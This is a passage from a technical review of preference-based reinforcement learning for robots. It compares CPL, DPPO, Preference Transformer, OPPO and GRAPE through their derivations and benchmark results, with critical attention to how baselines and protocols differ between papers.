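More formally, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $V^*(s)$ be the value of acting optimally from the start. The regret of one action is $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$. Its negative is called the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)$. A segment's score is the discounted sum of its advantages, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a probability as before. If actions have predictable effects, the sum over a segment of $k$ steps simplifies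 to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^k V^*(s_k)-V^*(s_0).$$

The score is the summed reward, plus the value of the robot's final position, minus the value of its starting position. A clip therefore doesn't score higher just because the robot started in a good position. If people favour a clip because the robot started upright, the regret model misrepresents their preferences.

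Cho and colleagues plotted true reward and regret for a task in which an arm moves an object between bins. The reward came mostly at the end, while the regret was spread over the whole attempt. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to text, on the grounds that people judge behaviour by imagining what could have happened instead.

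The distant-goal example is a good argument against using the true reward to predict people's choices, but a weaker one against learned reward models, which can reward progress toward the goal if the labels favour it.

### From regret to a loss

CPL gets from advantages to policies through maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

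The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and the values $Q^*$ and $V^*$ now include future bonuses. In each state, the best policy maximizes the average of $Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This is the problem that DPO solves for a single response, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward and no reference policy, so the solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}}.$$

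For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The logarithm of the denominator, multiplied by $\alpha$, is exactly $V^*(s)$. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

In DPO's derivation, the partition function cancels only because both responses answer the same prompt. Here the advantage already subtracts the corresponding term in every state, so the two segments can begin in different places. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ gives each segment a score and the pair a loss:

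$$S_\theta(\sigma)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{S_\theta(\sigma^-)-S_\theta(\sigma^+)}\big)\Big].$$

Hejna and colleagues set $\gamma=1$ in their experiments, which makes this loss the same as the plain segment loss that we compared with PEBBLE's relabelling. DPO is the special case in which the segments are one step long and share a starting state, with a reference policy added.

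Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy if people follow the regret model and supply unlimited comparisons. They also prove that with any amount of data, the learned policy is optimal for some reward function. The second result is a weak guarantee, because every policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward function $\alpha\log\pi$. It still favors CPL over fitting a separate network to $A^*$, whose outputs might not be the optimal advantages of any reward function.

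### Why finite data leave many solutions

The larger of the two MetaWorld datasets has 20,000 segments of 64 steps, or 1.28 million state-action pairs, but only 10,000 comparisons. If the policy could set the log-probability of each state-action pair separately, it could change in more than a million independent ways without affecting the loss. Comparing every segment with every other doesn't solve this, because the loss still depends only on differences between segment scores. A full ranking of 2,500 segments contains about 3.1 million comparisons, but only 2,499 of those differences are independent.

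Some of these solutions put most of their probability on actions not in the data, as DPO could with response C in the three-response example. This can do more damage in robot control, because an unfamiliar action can take the robot to an unfamiliar state, where it must choose another action.

To counter this, CPL multiplies the rejected segment's score by a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Hejna and colleagues adapted this "bias regularizer" from An and colleagues' direct method. Raising both segments' scores by the same amount leaves the original loss unchanged but lowers the regularized loss, so among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, training favours the ones that give the recorded actions higher probability.

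The effect can be calculated for the MetaWorld policies, which add a fixed amount of random variation to an average action. Apart from constants, an action's log-probability is then minus the squared distance between it and the average action. Suppose a person prefers a push of 0.6 to a push of 0.4 in the same state. Without the regularizer, a harder push always lowers the loss. With $\lambda=0.5$, the value used in the main experiments, the loss is lowest at a push of 0.8, which still overshoots the preferred action.

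Hejna and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate the recorded actions before applying the preference loss. This improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

### The MetaWorld experiment

Hejna and colleagues produced the log by training one policy per task, aiming for a success rate of about 50%, and running each for 2,500 episodes with added noise. The actual success rates ranged from 16% on Button Press to 60% on Drawer Open. They then randomly sampled 64-step segments. The "dense" dataset had 2,500 segments, with every pair compared. The "sparse" dataset had 20,000 segments, each used in a single comparison.

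The labels in this experiment came from an oracle rather than from people. The oracle was a soft actor-critic model trained until it succeeded every time. The researchers used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret and marked the segment with less regret as preferred.

The main two-stage baseline was Preference IQL (P-IQL). It fits a reward model on the assumption that people prefer behavior with higher total reward, then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Implicit Q-learning estimates the value that the better recorded actions can achieve, then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that do better than expected. It never estimates the value of an action outside the recorded data.

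A simpler baseline, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), first imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones. The researchers also ran PPO with a learned reward model and 3.84 million extra transitions collected online.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four runs for state inputs (such as the positions of the arm and objects) and three runs for 64-by-64-pixel camera images. The last column is the unweighted average of the six tasks.

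| Input and labels | Method | Bin Picking | Button Press | Door Open | Drawer Open | Plate Slide | Sweep Into | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, dense | PPO | 83.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 51.5 | 55.3 | 59.9 |
| | SFT | 66.9 | 21.6 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| | P-IQL | 70.6 | 16.2 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.6 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| | CPL | 80.0 | 24.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
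| State, sparse | PPO | 68.0 | 24.5 | 82.8 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| | SFT | 67.0 | 21.4 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 41.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| | P-IQL | 75.0 | 19.5 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 63.1 |
| | CPL | 83.2 | 29.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |
| Images, dense | SFT | 74.7 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 44.5 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| | P-IQL | 83.7 | 22.1 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 51.2 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| | CPL | 80.0 | 27.5 | 73.6 | 80.3 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
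| Images, sparse | SFT | 71.5 | 22.3 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 41.3 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
| | P-IQL | 80.0 | 27.2 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 54.8 | 72.5 | 64.9 |
| | CPL | 78.5 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 65.4 |

With state inputs, CPL beat P-IQL on all six tasks with dense labels and on five of six with sparse labels. Its average lead was about 10 points with dense labels and 5 with sparse labels. With images and sparse labels, the two were roughly level. P-IQL was ahead on four tasks, mostly by small margins, but CPL had a slightly higher average.

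On every task with state inputs, CPL outperformed a policy that imitated the 10% of episodes with the highest true reward, so it did more than copy the best behaviour in the data.

CPL was also smaller and faster to train. For 200,000 training steps from images on one graphics card, CPL used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours, while P-IQL used 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours. CPL trains only a policy, whereas P-IQL also trains a reward model and two kinds of value function. However, CPL's loss covers whole segments, so long segments need a lot of memory.

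### Did the setup favour CPL?

The oracle's labels followed regret, as CPL assumes human preferences do. Hejna and colleagues reply that such labels should help P-IQL too. A reward model fitted to regret labels learns to approximate the optimal advantage. Using that advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged and makes the task much easier, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

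The reply is correct if the reward model is accurate, but it also shows that the test was unusual. The oracle had already solved the task, so its labels contained the long-range planning that a value function is supposed to provide. P-IQL's value functions could therefore add little, but they could still accumulate the reward model's errors over future steps. They would have been more useful if the labels had been based on summed reward.

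Tuning also explains part of the gap. Hejna and colleagues tuned every method with 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings when they varied the number of comparisons over a fixed set of 5,000 segments. CPL improved with more comparisons on every task but Plate Slide, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. On Door Open, the reward model's loss was close to zero with two comparisons per segment but ended at about 0.16 with 16, which suggests it did not fit the larger dataset well. They count this sensitivity to tuning as a drawback of P-IQL, which is reasonable, but retuning the reward model might have narrowed the gap.

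The image results suggest that value learning was another weak point for P-IQL. Switching from state inputs to images raised P-IQL's average by about 5 points with dense labels and 2 with sparse labels, while CPL's fell slightly in both cases. The researchers randomly shifted the training images, which they think mainly helped P-IQL by improving its value estimates. If so, some of CPL's lead with state inputs came from P-IQL's poor value estimates rather than its reward model.

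The scores also depend on knowing when to stop training. Hejna and colleagues tested each policy regularly, averaged the results over eight neighbouring checkpoints and all runs, and reported the peak. They used the peak because supervised methods such as CPL can overfit if training continues, whereas P-IQL takes longer to overfit. A user working entirely offline couldn't find the peak without running the robot.

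PPO's results suggest that online data alone did not decide the outcome. PPO had 3.84 million extra transitions but beat CPL in only three of the twelve comparisons from state inputs. Hejna and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning it and found it very sensitive to the weight of the KL penalty. However, the extra transitions came without new preference labels and the reward model stayed fixed, so the result doesn't contradict Christiano and colleagues' finding that fresh labels matter.

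### Removing only the reward network

CPL removes both the reward model and value learning, so its results can't show which of the two was responsible for P-IQL's lower scores. In 2023 Hejna and Sadigh introduced a method called inverse preference learning, which removes only the reward network. It relies on the fact that a value function already implies a reward:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

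This is the usual rule for training a critic, rearranged to solve for the reward. Inverse preference learning puts $r_Q$ into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains $Q$ on the comparisons, which saves parameters because it doesn't need to fit a separate reward model first. But like P-IQL, it still has to estimate the value of future states and extract a policy from those estimates, and the image results cast doubt on that part of P-IQL.

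*Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* gives another reason to distrust value estimates. When rewards are rare and data is limited, a value function can become too optimistic about situations the dataset barely covers. The paper's method builds on contrastive preference learning and avoids estimating a value function directly.

### Later tests of CPL

Cho and colleagues, who developed PPL, reran CPL using the original code and data. They matched the published scores fairly closely except on Plate Slide and on Bin Picking with sparse labels. On Plate Slide, CPL's success rate fell from 61% to 45% with dense labels and from 56% to 41% with sparse ones. On Bin Picking with sparse labels, it fell from 83% to 69%, though that result varied a lot between runs.

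With the rerun scores, CPL averages 64% on the dense data, still well above P-IQL's published 56%. On the sparse data, it averages 62%, slightly below P-IQL's 63%, and leads on three tasks instead of five. The comparison is rough because Cho and colleagues didn't rerun P-IQL on the original data, but it suggests that CPL's lead is more reliable with dense labels than with sparse ones.

They then generated new data and trained all the methods on the same labels. Two of the new datasets came from policies with a success rate of about 50%, and the other two mixed in behaviour from policies that succeeded only about 20% of the time. These are the average success rates over the six tasks:

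| New dataset | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% policies, dense labels | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| 50% policies, sparse labels | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed policies, dense labels | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed policies, sparse labels | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

P-IQL beat CPL in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. CPL did worse than even SFT, which only imitates the preferred segments, in 21 of them.

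Cho and colleagues attribute CPL's poor results to its assumption that every segment came from the best policy, which PPL was designed to correct. This could explain why CPL did especially badly on the mixed data. But CPL also trailed on the data from the 50% policies, and the experiments differed from the original ones in other ways. Cho and colleagues kept the behaviour after each success, which the original code had removed, and their method of estimating regret may have produced noisier labels. Their listed settings also turn off dropout, which reduces overfitting, except when reproducing the original results, although Hejna and colleagues had found that dropout helped every method.

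The reversal doesn't show that offline robot learning needs a reward model, because PPL, which is also a direct method, had a higher average than P-IQL on all four datasets with about 6% as many parameters. It won 14 of the 24 individual comparisons. However, PPL used the action probabilities of the policies that generated each segment, which P-IQL did not have. When Cho and colleagues replaced these probabilities with a guess, PPL's performance dropped slightly on the data from the 50% policies and substantially on the mixed data.

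OPPO, another direct method that learns offline from preferences without a reward model, has done much worse. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on seven MetaWorld tasks, using a simulated judge that skipped overly similar pairs. In the setting with fewer skipped pairs, OPPO's success rate averaged about 6%, against 46% for OPRL and 37% for LiRE, which both learn reward models. OPPO doesn't use CPL's loss, so these results are weak evidence about CPL, but they show that leaving out the reward model doesn't guarantee good offline performance.

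Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on human labels for simulated locomotion, with mixed results. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses human labels for simulated driving to compare CPL with a two-stage method that learns separate models of reward and safety. People who didn't know which method produced each drive judged 77% of CPL's drives safe, against 63% for the two-stage method, and rated CPL slightly higher for completing the task. The test covered only two driving tasks, with ten drives per method in each of three runs. The feedback also differed, since CPL learned from overall preferences while the two-stage method used separate judgements of task performance and safety.

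## Human preference labels on locomotion and robot-hand data

Hejna and colleagues' main experiments used thousands of comparisons generated by a program. Other offline experiments use 100 to 500 human comparisons per task and a much larger log of unlabelled behaviour. In this setting, a direct method called DPPO beat the leading two-stage method by 11 points on locomotion in 2023, but that lead depends almost entirely on whose scores for the two-stage method one accepts.

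The logs come from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. In its locomotion tasks, a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged walker or "half-cheetah" must run forward without falling over. A "medium-replay" log contains a policy's varied behaviour as it learned to perform moderately well, and a "medium-expert" log mixes moderate and expert behaviour. Most of these experiments use a normalized scale on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

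Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled the hopper and walker data themselves, giving 500 labels for each medium-replay log and 100 for each medium-expert log. An and colleagues followed the same procedure for the half-cheetah and for a robot arm in a kitchen, labelling the data themselves using written rules. For the half-cheetah, the rule was to prefer the robot that got further and, in a tie, the steadier one. Such labels are probably cleaner than labels from the public would be. Even so, Kim and colleagues found that their labels often differed from those of a program that added up the true reward, partly because the program did not account for context such as which way the robot was facing.

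Each segment lasts 100 steps, so 100 comparisons between two segments cover at most 20,000 steps of the log. Every method below needs some way to learn from the rest.

### Preference Transformer

Kim and colleagues' method is a two-stage one with an unusual reward model. The reward models of Christiano and colleagues and of PEBBLE score each step from the current state and action alone, and count every step equally. A person who watches a clip remembers what came before, and may decide on the strength of one striking moment. Preference Transformer therefore gives a segment the score

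$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on all the steps up to $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. The weights sum to 1. The network trains on the human labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. On a maze task, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

The trained network then labels every step in the log with $\hat r_t$, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), the offline algorithm behind the P-IQL baseline, learns a policy from the labeled data. This second stage does not use the weights, so a step that the network weighted heavily in predicting the person's choice gets no extra credit when the policy is learned.

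On the four hopper and walker logs, Preference Transformer averaged 83.7, close to the 84.4 that IQL reached with the true reward. An ordinary step-by-step reward model averaged 62.4 from the same labels. Both methods learn a reward model first, so the 21-point gap comes from the design of that model.

### DPPO: distances and a preference predictor

DPPO stands for direct preference-based policy optimization, and is a version of neither DPO nor PPO. An and colleagues start from the idea that a good policy should act more like the preferred segment than like the rejected one. At each recorded state the policy proposes an action $\tilde a$, and its distance from the segment is the average gap between the proposed and the recorded actions:

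$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{t=0}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[\lVert\tilde a-a_t\rVert_2\big].$$

For each pair, training then maximizes a contrastive score, which is high when the policy is near the preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and far from the rejected segment $\sigma^-$:

$$\log\frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}+e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls the bias regularizer that CPL later adopted, and setting it to 1 turns the regularizer off. The two losses have the same form, except that this one uses a distance where CPL uses log-probabilities.

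The choice of distance affects where the policy ends up. In the earlier example, a person prefers a push of 0.6 to a push of 0.4 in the same state. CPL with $\lambda=0.5$ converges to a push of 0.8. Under DPPO with $\lambda=1$, every push of 0.6 or more gets the same score. If $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the best push under DPPO is 0.6, because beyond 0.6 both distances grow at the same rate and the distance to the preferred action has more weight.

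The policy could train on the labelled pairs alone, but to use the rest of the log, An and colleagues first fit a preference predictor. The predictor is a transformer, adapted from Kim and colleagues' design, that compares whole segments and does not have to produce a reward for each step. They train it on the human labels by ordinary classification. Because it could otherwise predict a strong preference between two nearly identical segments, they add a smoothness term that pushes its prediction towards 50% when the segments come from the same trajectory and start only a few steps apart.

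The system then relabels the data by drawing pairs of segments from the unlabelled log and using the predictor to choose the preferred segment in each pair. The policy trains on these choices. DPPO's relabelling therefore attaches a preference to each pair, whereas PEBBLE's attaches a reward to each step. The preferences are binary, so one predicted with 51% confidence counts as much as one predicted with 99% confidence. An and colleagues name this as something to improve.

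### DPPO's results

An and colleagues compared DPPO with Preference Transformer on six locomotion logs, two logs for a robot hand that manipulates a pen, and two for the kitchen arm. These are the average normalized scores over five runs:

| Tasks | IQL with the true reward | Preference Transformer with IQL | The same, plus the smoothness term | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 82.7 | 67.8 | not reported | 78.8 |
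| Robot hand | 52.6 | 48.0 | 51.8 | 75.7 |
| Kitchen | 54.7 | 44.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |

The smoothness term is used to train the predictor and isn't part of the direct loss, so An and colleagues also tried it on the baseline. It cut DPPO's lead from about 7 points to less than 2 on the kitchen data, but closed only 4 points of the 28-point gap on the robot-hand data.

DPPO's best result is on the robot hand, but errors in the learned reward explain little of it. IQL with the true reward scored 52.6, so a perfect copy of that reward would have raised the baseline by about 5 points and still left it 23 points behind DPPO. The baseline's weakness must lie mostly in how IQL learns a policy. An and colleagues suspect that value learning works poorly with the hand's 24-dimensional actions, since the other robots' actions have between 3 and 9 dimensions. The baseline's scores also varied widely between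 runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points on one of the two logs.

Changing the offline algorithm while keeping Preference Transformer's rewards had effects just as large. An and colleagues also paired the reward model with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data. This raised the score on Hopper-medium-expert from 67.8 to 89.2 but lowered it on Walker-medium-expert from 109.8 to 77.7. Both changes are larger than DPPO's average lead on locomotion.

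### The same baseline in three papers

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on the four hopper and walker logs with the same human labels. Preference Transformer scored 76.6 on Walker-medium-replay, compared with 48.3 for CPL, but CPL scored higher on Hopper-medium-expert, with 109.1 to 86.7. The other two results were closer, and Preference Transformer had the higher average across all four.

*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a third direct method, OPPO. An encoder turns each recorded trajectory into a vector, and the policy learns to reproduce the trajectory from that vector. Meanwhile, OPPO searches for an ideal vector that lies closer to those of preferred trajectories than to those of rejected ones. After training, the policy receives this ideal vector as input. OPPO trains the encoder and policy on the unlabelled log, so it needs no relabelling. Kang and colleagues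 report that OPPO scored an average of 12 points higher than the results Kim and colleagues had published.

The table puts the four shared logs side by side. The first three columns of scores are all for Preference Transformer with IQL.

| Log | Kim and colleagues | An and colleagues | Hejna and colleagues | DPPO | CPL | OPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay | 84.5 | 59.7 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 93.1 |
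| Hopper-medium-expert | 69.0 | 67.8 | 86.7 | 107.2 | 109.1 | 107.8 |
| Walker-medium-replay | 71.3 | 43.3 | 76.6 | 50.9 | 48.3 | 74.9 |
| Walker-medium-expert | 110.1 | 109.8 | 110.2 | 108.6 | 109.2 | 106.4 |
| Average | 83.7 | 70.2 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 95.6 |

The two-stage method scored 43.3 on Walker-medium-replay in one paper and 76.6 in another. DPPO averaged 78.8 across six tasks, compared with 67.8 for the two-stage baseline, which included the lower Walker score. Replacing four of An and colleagues' baseline scores with Hejna and colleagues', and keeping the two half-cheetah scores, raises the baseline average to about 79.7, slightly above DPPO's. With Kim and colleagues' original scores, the baseline averages about 76.8, 2 points below DPPO.

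This recalculation mixes results from papers whose protocols may differ, so it can't establish that Preference Transformer is the better method. One known difference is that An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 human labels for Walker-medium-replay, saying that a smaller set was enough for reasonable performance. That may have lowered both methods' scores there, but it can't explain Hopper-medium-replay, where they used all 500 labels and the baseline still scored 19 to 25 points lower than elsewhere. Scores on Hopper-medium-replay also differ between papers when the true reward is used. IQL with the true reward scored 100.5 in An and colleagues' paper and 83.1 in Kim and colleagues'. The ordinary step-by-step reward model scored 11.6 on the same dataset in one paper and 60.2 in another.

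DPPO does give more consistent results. On the hopper and walker logs, its standard deviation never exceeded about 5 points, while the baseline's was 26 to 40 points on three of the four logs in An and colleagues' runs. In a further test with 200 labels, the baseline hopper learned to stand still. Someone who can do only one training run might reasonably choose DPPO for its consistency alone, although the baseline was much steadier in Kim and colleagues' own runs on the two medium-replay logs.

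### A learned model on both sides

DPPO and CPL scored within 3 points of each other on every log in the table. CPL assumes that people judge by regret and DPPO does not, but their procedures were almost the same on these tasks. Hejna and colleagues found 100 to 500 labels too few for CPL in its plain form, so they followed An and colleagues and fitted a predictor to the human labels, using an architecture from Preference Transformer. The predictor took whole segments as input and supplied the dense comparisons that CPL trained on.

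Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did badly on Walker-medium-replay because a single person labelled the dataset using a fixed set of rules, which may not track regret. DPPO's similar score counts against this explanation, because DPPO should not have suffered if the labels didn't track regret. But DPPO had fewer labels there, so the two low scores could have different causes.

All three methods fit a transformer to the same few hundred human preference labels and use it to annotate the logged data. Preference Transformer divides its evaluation of a segment into a reward for each step, and IQL then learns which actions lead to high reward later. DPPO and CPL use the transformer's preference between two whole segments to train the policy to imitate one more than the other. These experiments therefore compare two ways of using a learned preference model, and provide little evidence about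 learning without one. The missing comparison is a version of DPPO or CPL trained only on the human-labelled pairs. An and colleagues' ablations don't provide it, because they vary the strength of the two regularizers but keep the preference model.

OPPO comes closer to doing without such a model, but it still effectively learns to rank trajectories by their distance from its ideal vector. It is also hard to know how much to trust its high scores. On Hopper-medium-replay, OPPO averaged 93.1 with the human labels but 68.5 with 500 labels from a program, and it succeeded only about 6% of the time in Mu and colleagues' MetaWorld tests.

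In a small language experiment, An and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a direct preference loss, using the same learned predictor for both. They trained a predictor with 350 million parameters on 161,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses, then used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model in two ways. PPO treated the predictor's output as a reward. DPPO sampled two responses from the current policy and used the predictor to pick the better one. Human judges preferred the PPO model to the original on 66.7% of 300 prompts, and the DPPO model on 69.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The direct loss and reinforcement learning did about equally well when both used fresh samples and the same predictor, which was effectively a reward model.

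### Logs that hardly need a reward

High scores on D4RL are weak evidence of a good reward model if a bad one would have done as well. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) replaced every reward in a log with zero, or with the log's average reward, and trained policies as usual. On Hopper-medium-replay, a policy earned 1,046 points (on the task's own scale) when trained with the true reward and 1,127 when trained with the constant average. On Hopper-medium-expert, the figures were 623 and 616. Scores fell by 5% and 16% on the two half-cheetah logs that An and colleagues used. Rewards mattered far more in a maze whose log showed trips to random destinations, where the score fell from 135 to 35 or less.

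*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) explains how a policy can learn the right behaviour from a useless reward. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions whose consequences the data doesn't cover. A hopper's recording stops when it falls, so the data doesn't cover what happens after a fall, and a pessimistic policy learns to stay up. In many hopper and walker datasets, the robots that stayed up longest also travelled furthest, so a policy that only tries to stay within the data for as long as possible will run well, whatever the reward.

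This doesn't apply to every log in the table. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms and found that, on the medium-replay logs of the hopper and walker, policies trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with true ones. Those logs contain many ways of staying up, some slow. A good reward also mattered on Half-cheetah-medium-expert, because its recordings all have the same length. Shin and colleagues' contrary result for Hopper-medium-replay comes from a single algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, which seems to have made poor use of any reward. Even with the true reward, it scored half as much when trained on the expert hopper's log as on the mediocre hopper's.

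The methods differ most on Hopper-medium-expert and Walker-medium-replay, but the two gaps therefore support different conclusions. On Hopper-medium-expert, all three direct methods scored between 107 and 109, while IQL with the true reward scored only 84.1 in An and colleagues' paper and 73.6 in Kim and colleagues'. Since the direct methods beat IQL even when it had the correct reward, their advantage there reflects a weakness in IQL, not in reward learning. Walker-medium-replay does require information about the task. IQL with the true reward scored 73 to 75 on it, and Preference Transformer matched that in two papers out of three, while DPPO and CPL stayed near 50. Of these four logs, it is the strongest evidence for an explicit reward model, although OPPO reached 74.9 without one.

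In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets on which the quality of the reward would affect the results. They recorded everything that robot arms did while learning eight Meta-World tasks, and had a program label 500 pairs per task. DPPO succeeded 15% of the time on average, compared with 40% for a plain step-by-step reward model with IQL and 41% for Preference Transformer. With 1,000 labels, DPPO rose only to 16%. IQL with the true reward reached 86%, so a better learned reward could have helped a lot.

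The program judged segments by their summed true reward, which is how reward models assume preferences are formed, so human labels might have narrowed the gap. But An and colleagues had also found DPPO ahead on D4RL with program-generated labels, so the source of the labels can't explain the whole reversal, and the new logs are the more likely reason.

Choi and colleagues' two-stage method, LiRE, reached a 75% success rate from the same 500 answers. It compares each new segment with those already in a ranked list to find its place, which yields about 11 usable pairs per answer. It also replaces the exponentials in Bradley-Terry with the scores themselves, which widens the gaps between good segments. Together, these changes nearly doubled the plain reward model's success rate without changing the offline algorithm. DPPO learned from independently drawn pairs, but ranked lists might have helped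 a direct method too, since CPL generally improved when each segment appeared in more comparisons.

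## Preference training of large pretrained robot policies

PEBBLE, CPL and DPPO trained small networks, one task at a time. Many robot researchers now start from a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a large network trained first on images and text and then to imitate robot demonstrations. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Preference training comes last, as it does for a language model.

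Both direct losses and learned scores have improved large robot policies, including on physical robots. It is harder to say which works better, because most of the experiments test only one.

### GRAPE: DPO on whole trajectories

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, treats control as a language task. It divides the range of each number in a motor command into 256 bins and outputs one token per number to indicate the bin. An action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so unmodified DPO can train the model on single actions.

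Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, extended the loss to complete attempts at a task. For an instruction $q$ and a trajectory $\zeta$ of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, the implicit reward is

$$s_\theta(\zeta)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t,q)}.$$

The rest is ordinary DPO, with two trajectories in place of two responses. The trajectories must start from the same state for the partition functions to cancel. The derivation also doesn't account for chance events, such as an object slipping.

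The loss gives every action in a trajectory the same weight. Suppose two attempts approach a bottle the same way, and one fails because the gripper closes too early. The gradients from the shared approach roughly cancel, so the policy learns mostly from the steps where the attempts differ. But it also learns from differences that don't affect the outcome, such as a slightly higher path.

No person compared the attempts. GRAPE scored each one with

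$$R(\zeta)=0.01\,\log\pi(\zeta)+0.01\,R_{\text{ext}}(\zeta)+2\,I_{\text{success}}(\zeta),$$

where the first term is the policy's own log-probability and the last adds 2 if the attempt succeeded. The middle term comes from cost functions that a language model writes for each stage of the task, for example to discourage collisions. GRAPE therefore has an explicit reward function, although nobody trained it on preferences, and uses it only to choose pairs.

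For the physical tests, a Franka arm made five attempts at each of 15 tasks, and the best and worst attempts at each task formed the training pairs. Each policy then ran 300 trials across 30 tasks. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of the trials, compared with 39.3% for DPO on single steps and 32.3% for OpenVLA with supervised training alone. All three started from the same model and demonstrations, but the supervised policy had no extra attempts to learn from. Single-step DPO used a different kind of label from GRAPE, so the 11-point gap between them doesn't come from the loss alone. No baseline used a learned reward.

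In simulation, Zhang and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed how they chose the pairs. The average success rate was 34.6% when they paired a random success with a random failure, and 43.1% when they chose pairs using the full score. The more detailed explicit score therefore added 8.5 percentage points, even though the method trains the policy directly on preferences. Two further rounds of training on new attempts added less than 2 points.

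*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRAPE's loss, which trains a policy directly from preferences, on OpenVLA in a simulated pick-and-place task. The policy improved steadily with PPO but learned poorly with GRAPE's loss. Both methods used the simulator's sparse reward for completing stages of the task, which the researchers converted into preferences for GRAPE's loss. However, PPO trained on fresh attempts, while GRAPE's loss used a fixed dataset. PPO also had a value function but no learned reward model, so the result supports online reinforcement learning with a correct reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRAPE's loss did poorly because the sparse reward made many trajectories hard to tell apart and the fixed data differed from what the policy encountered when it ran.

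### Diffusion and flow policies

Many newer policies generate actions from random noise instead of outputting tokens. A diffusion policy removes the noise in a series of small random steps, while a flow policy follows a learned velocity $v_\theta$ from the noise to an action. Both usually produce a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. They can represent several good ways of doing a task without averaging them, but DPO needs the probability of the final action, which is hard to calculate for these policies.

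For a flow that turns noise $z$ into a chunk $a$, the exact formula is

$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\log p_0(z)-\int_0^1 \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_t,t,s)}{\partial x_t}\right)dt,$$

where $p_0$ is the density of the noise and $x_t$ is the partly formed chunk at time $t$. The trace measures how much the flow spreads nearby points apart. A chunk of 50 steps with seven numbers each has 350 dimensions, so the matrix of derivatives has 122,500 entries, and the calculation needs its trace again and again along the path. Training would also have to differentiate through all of this.

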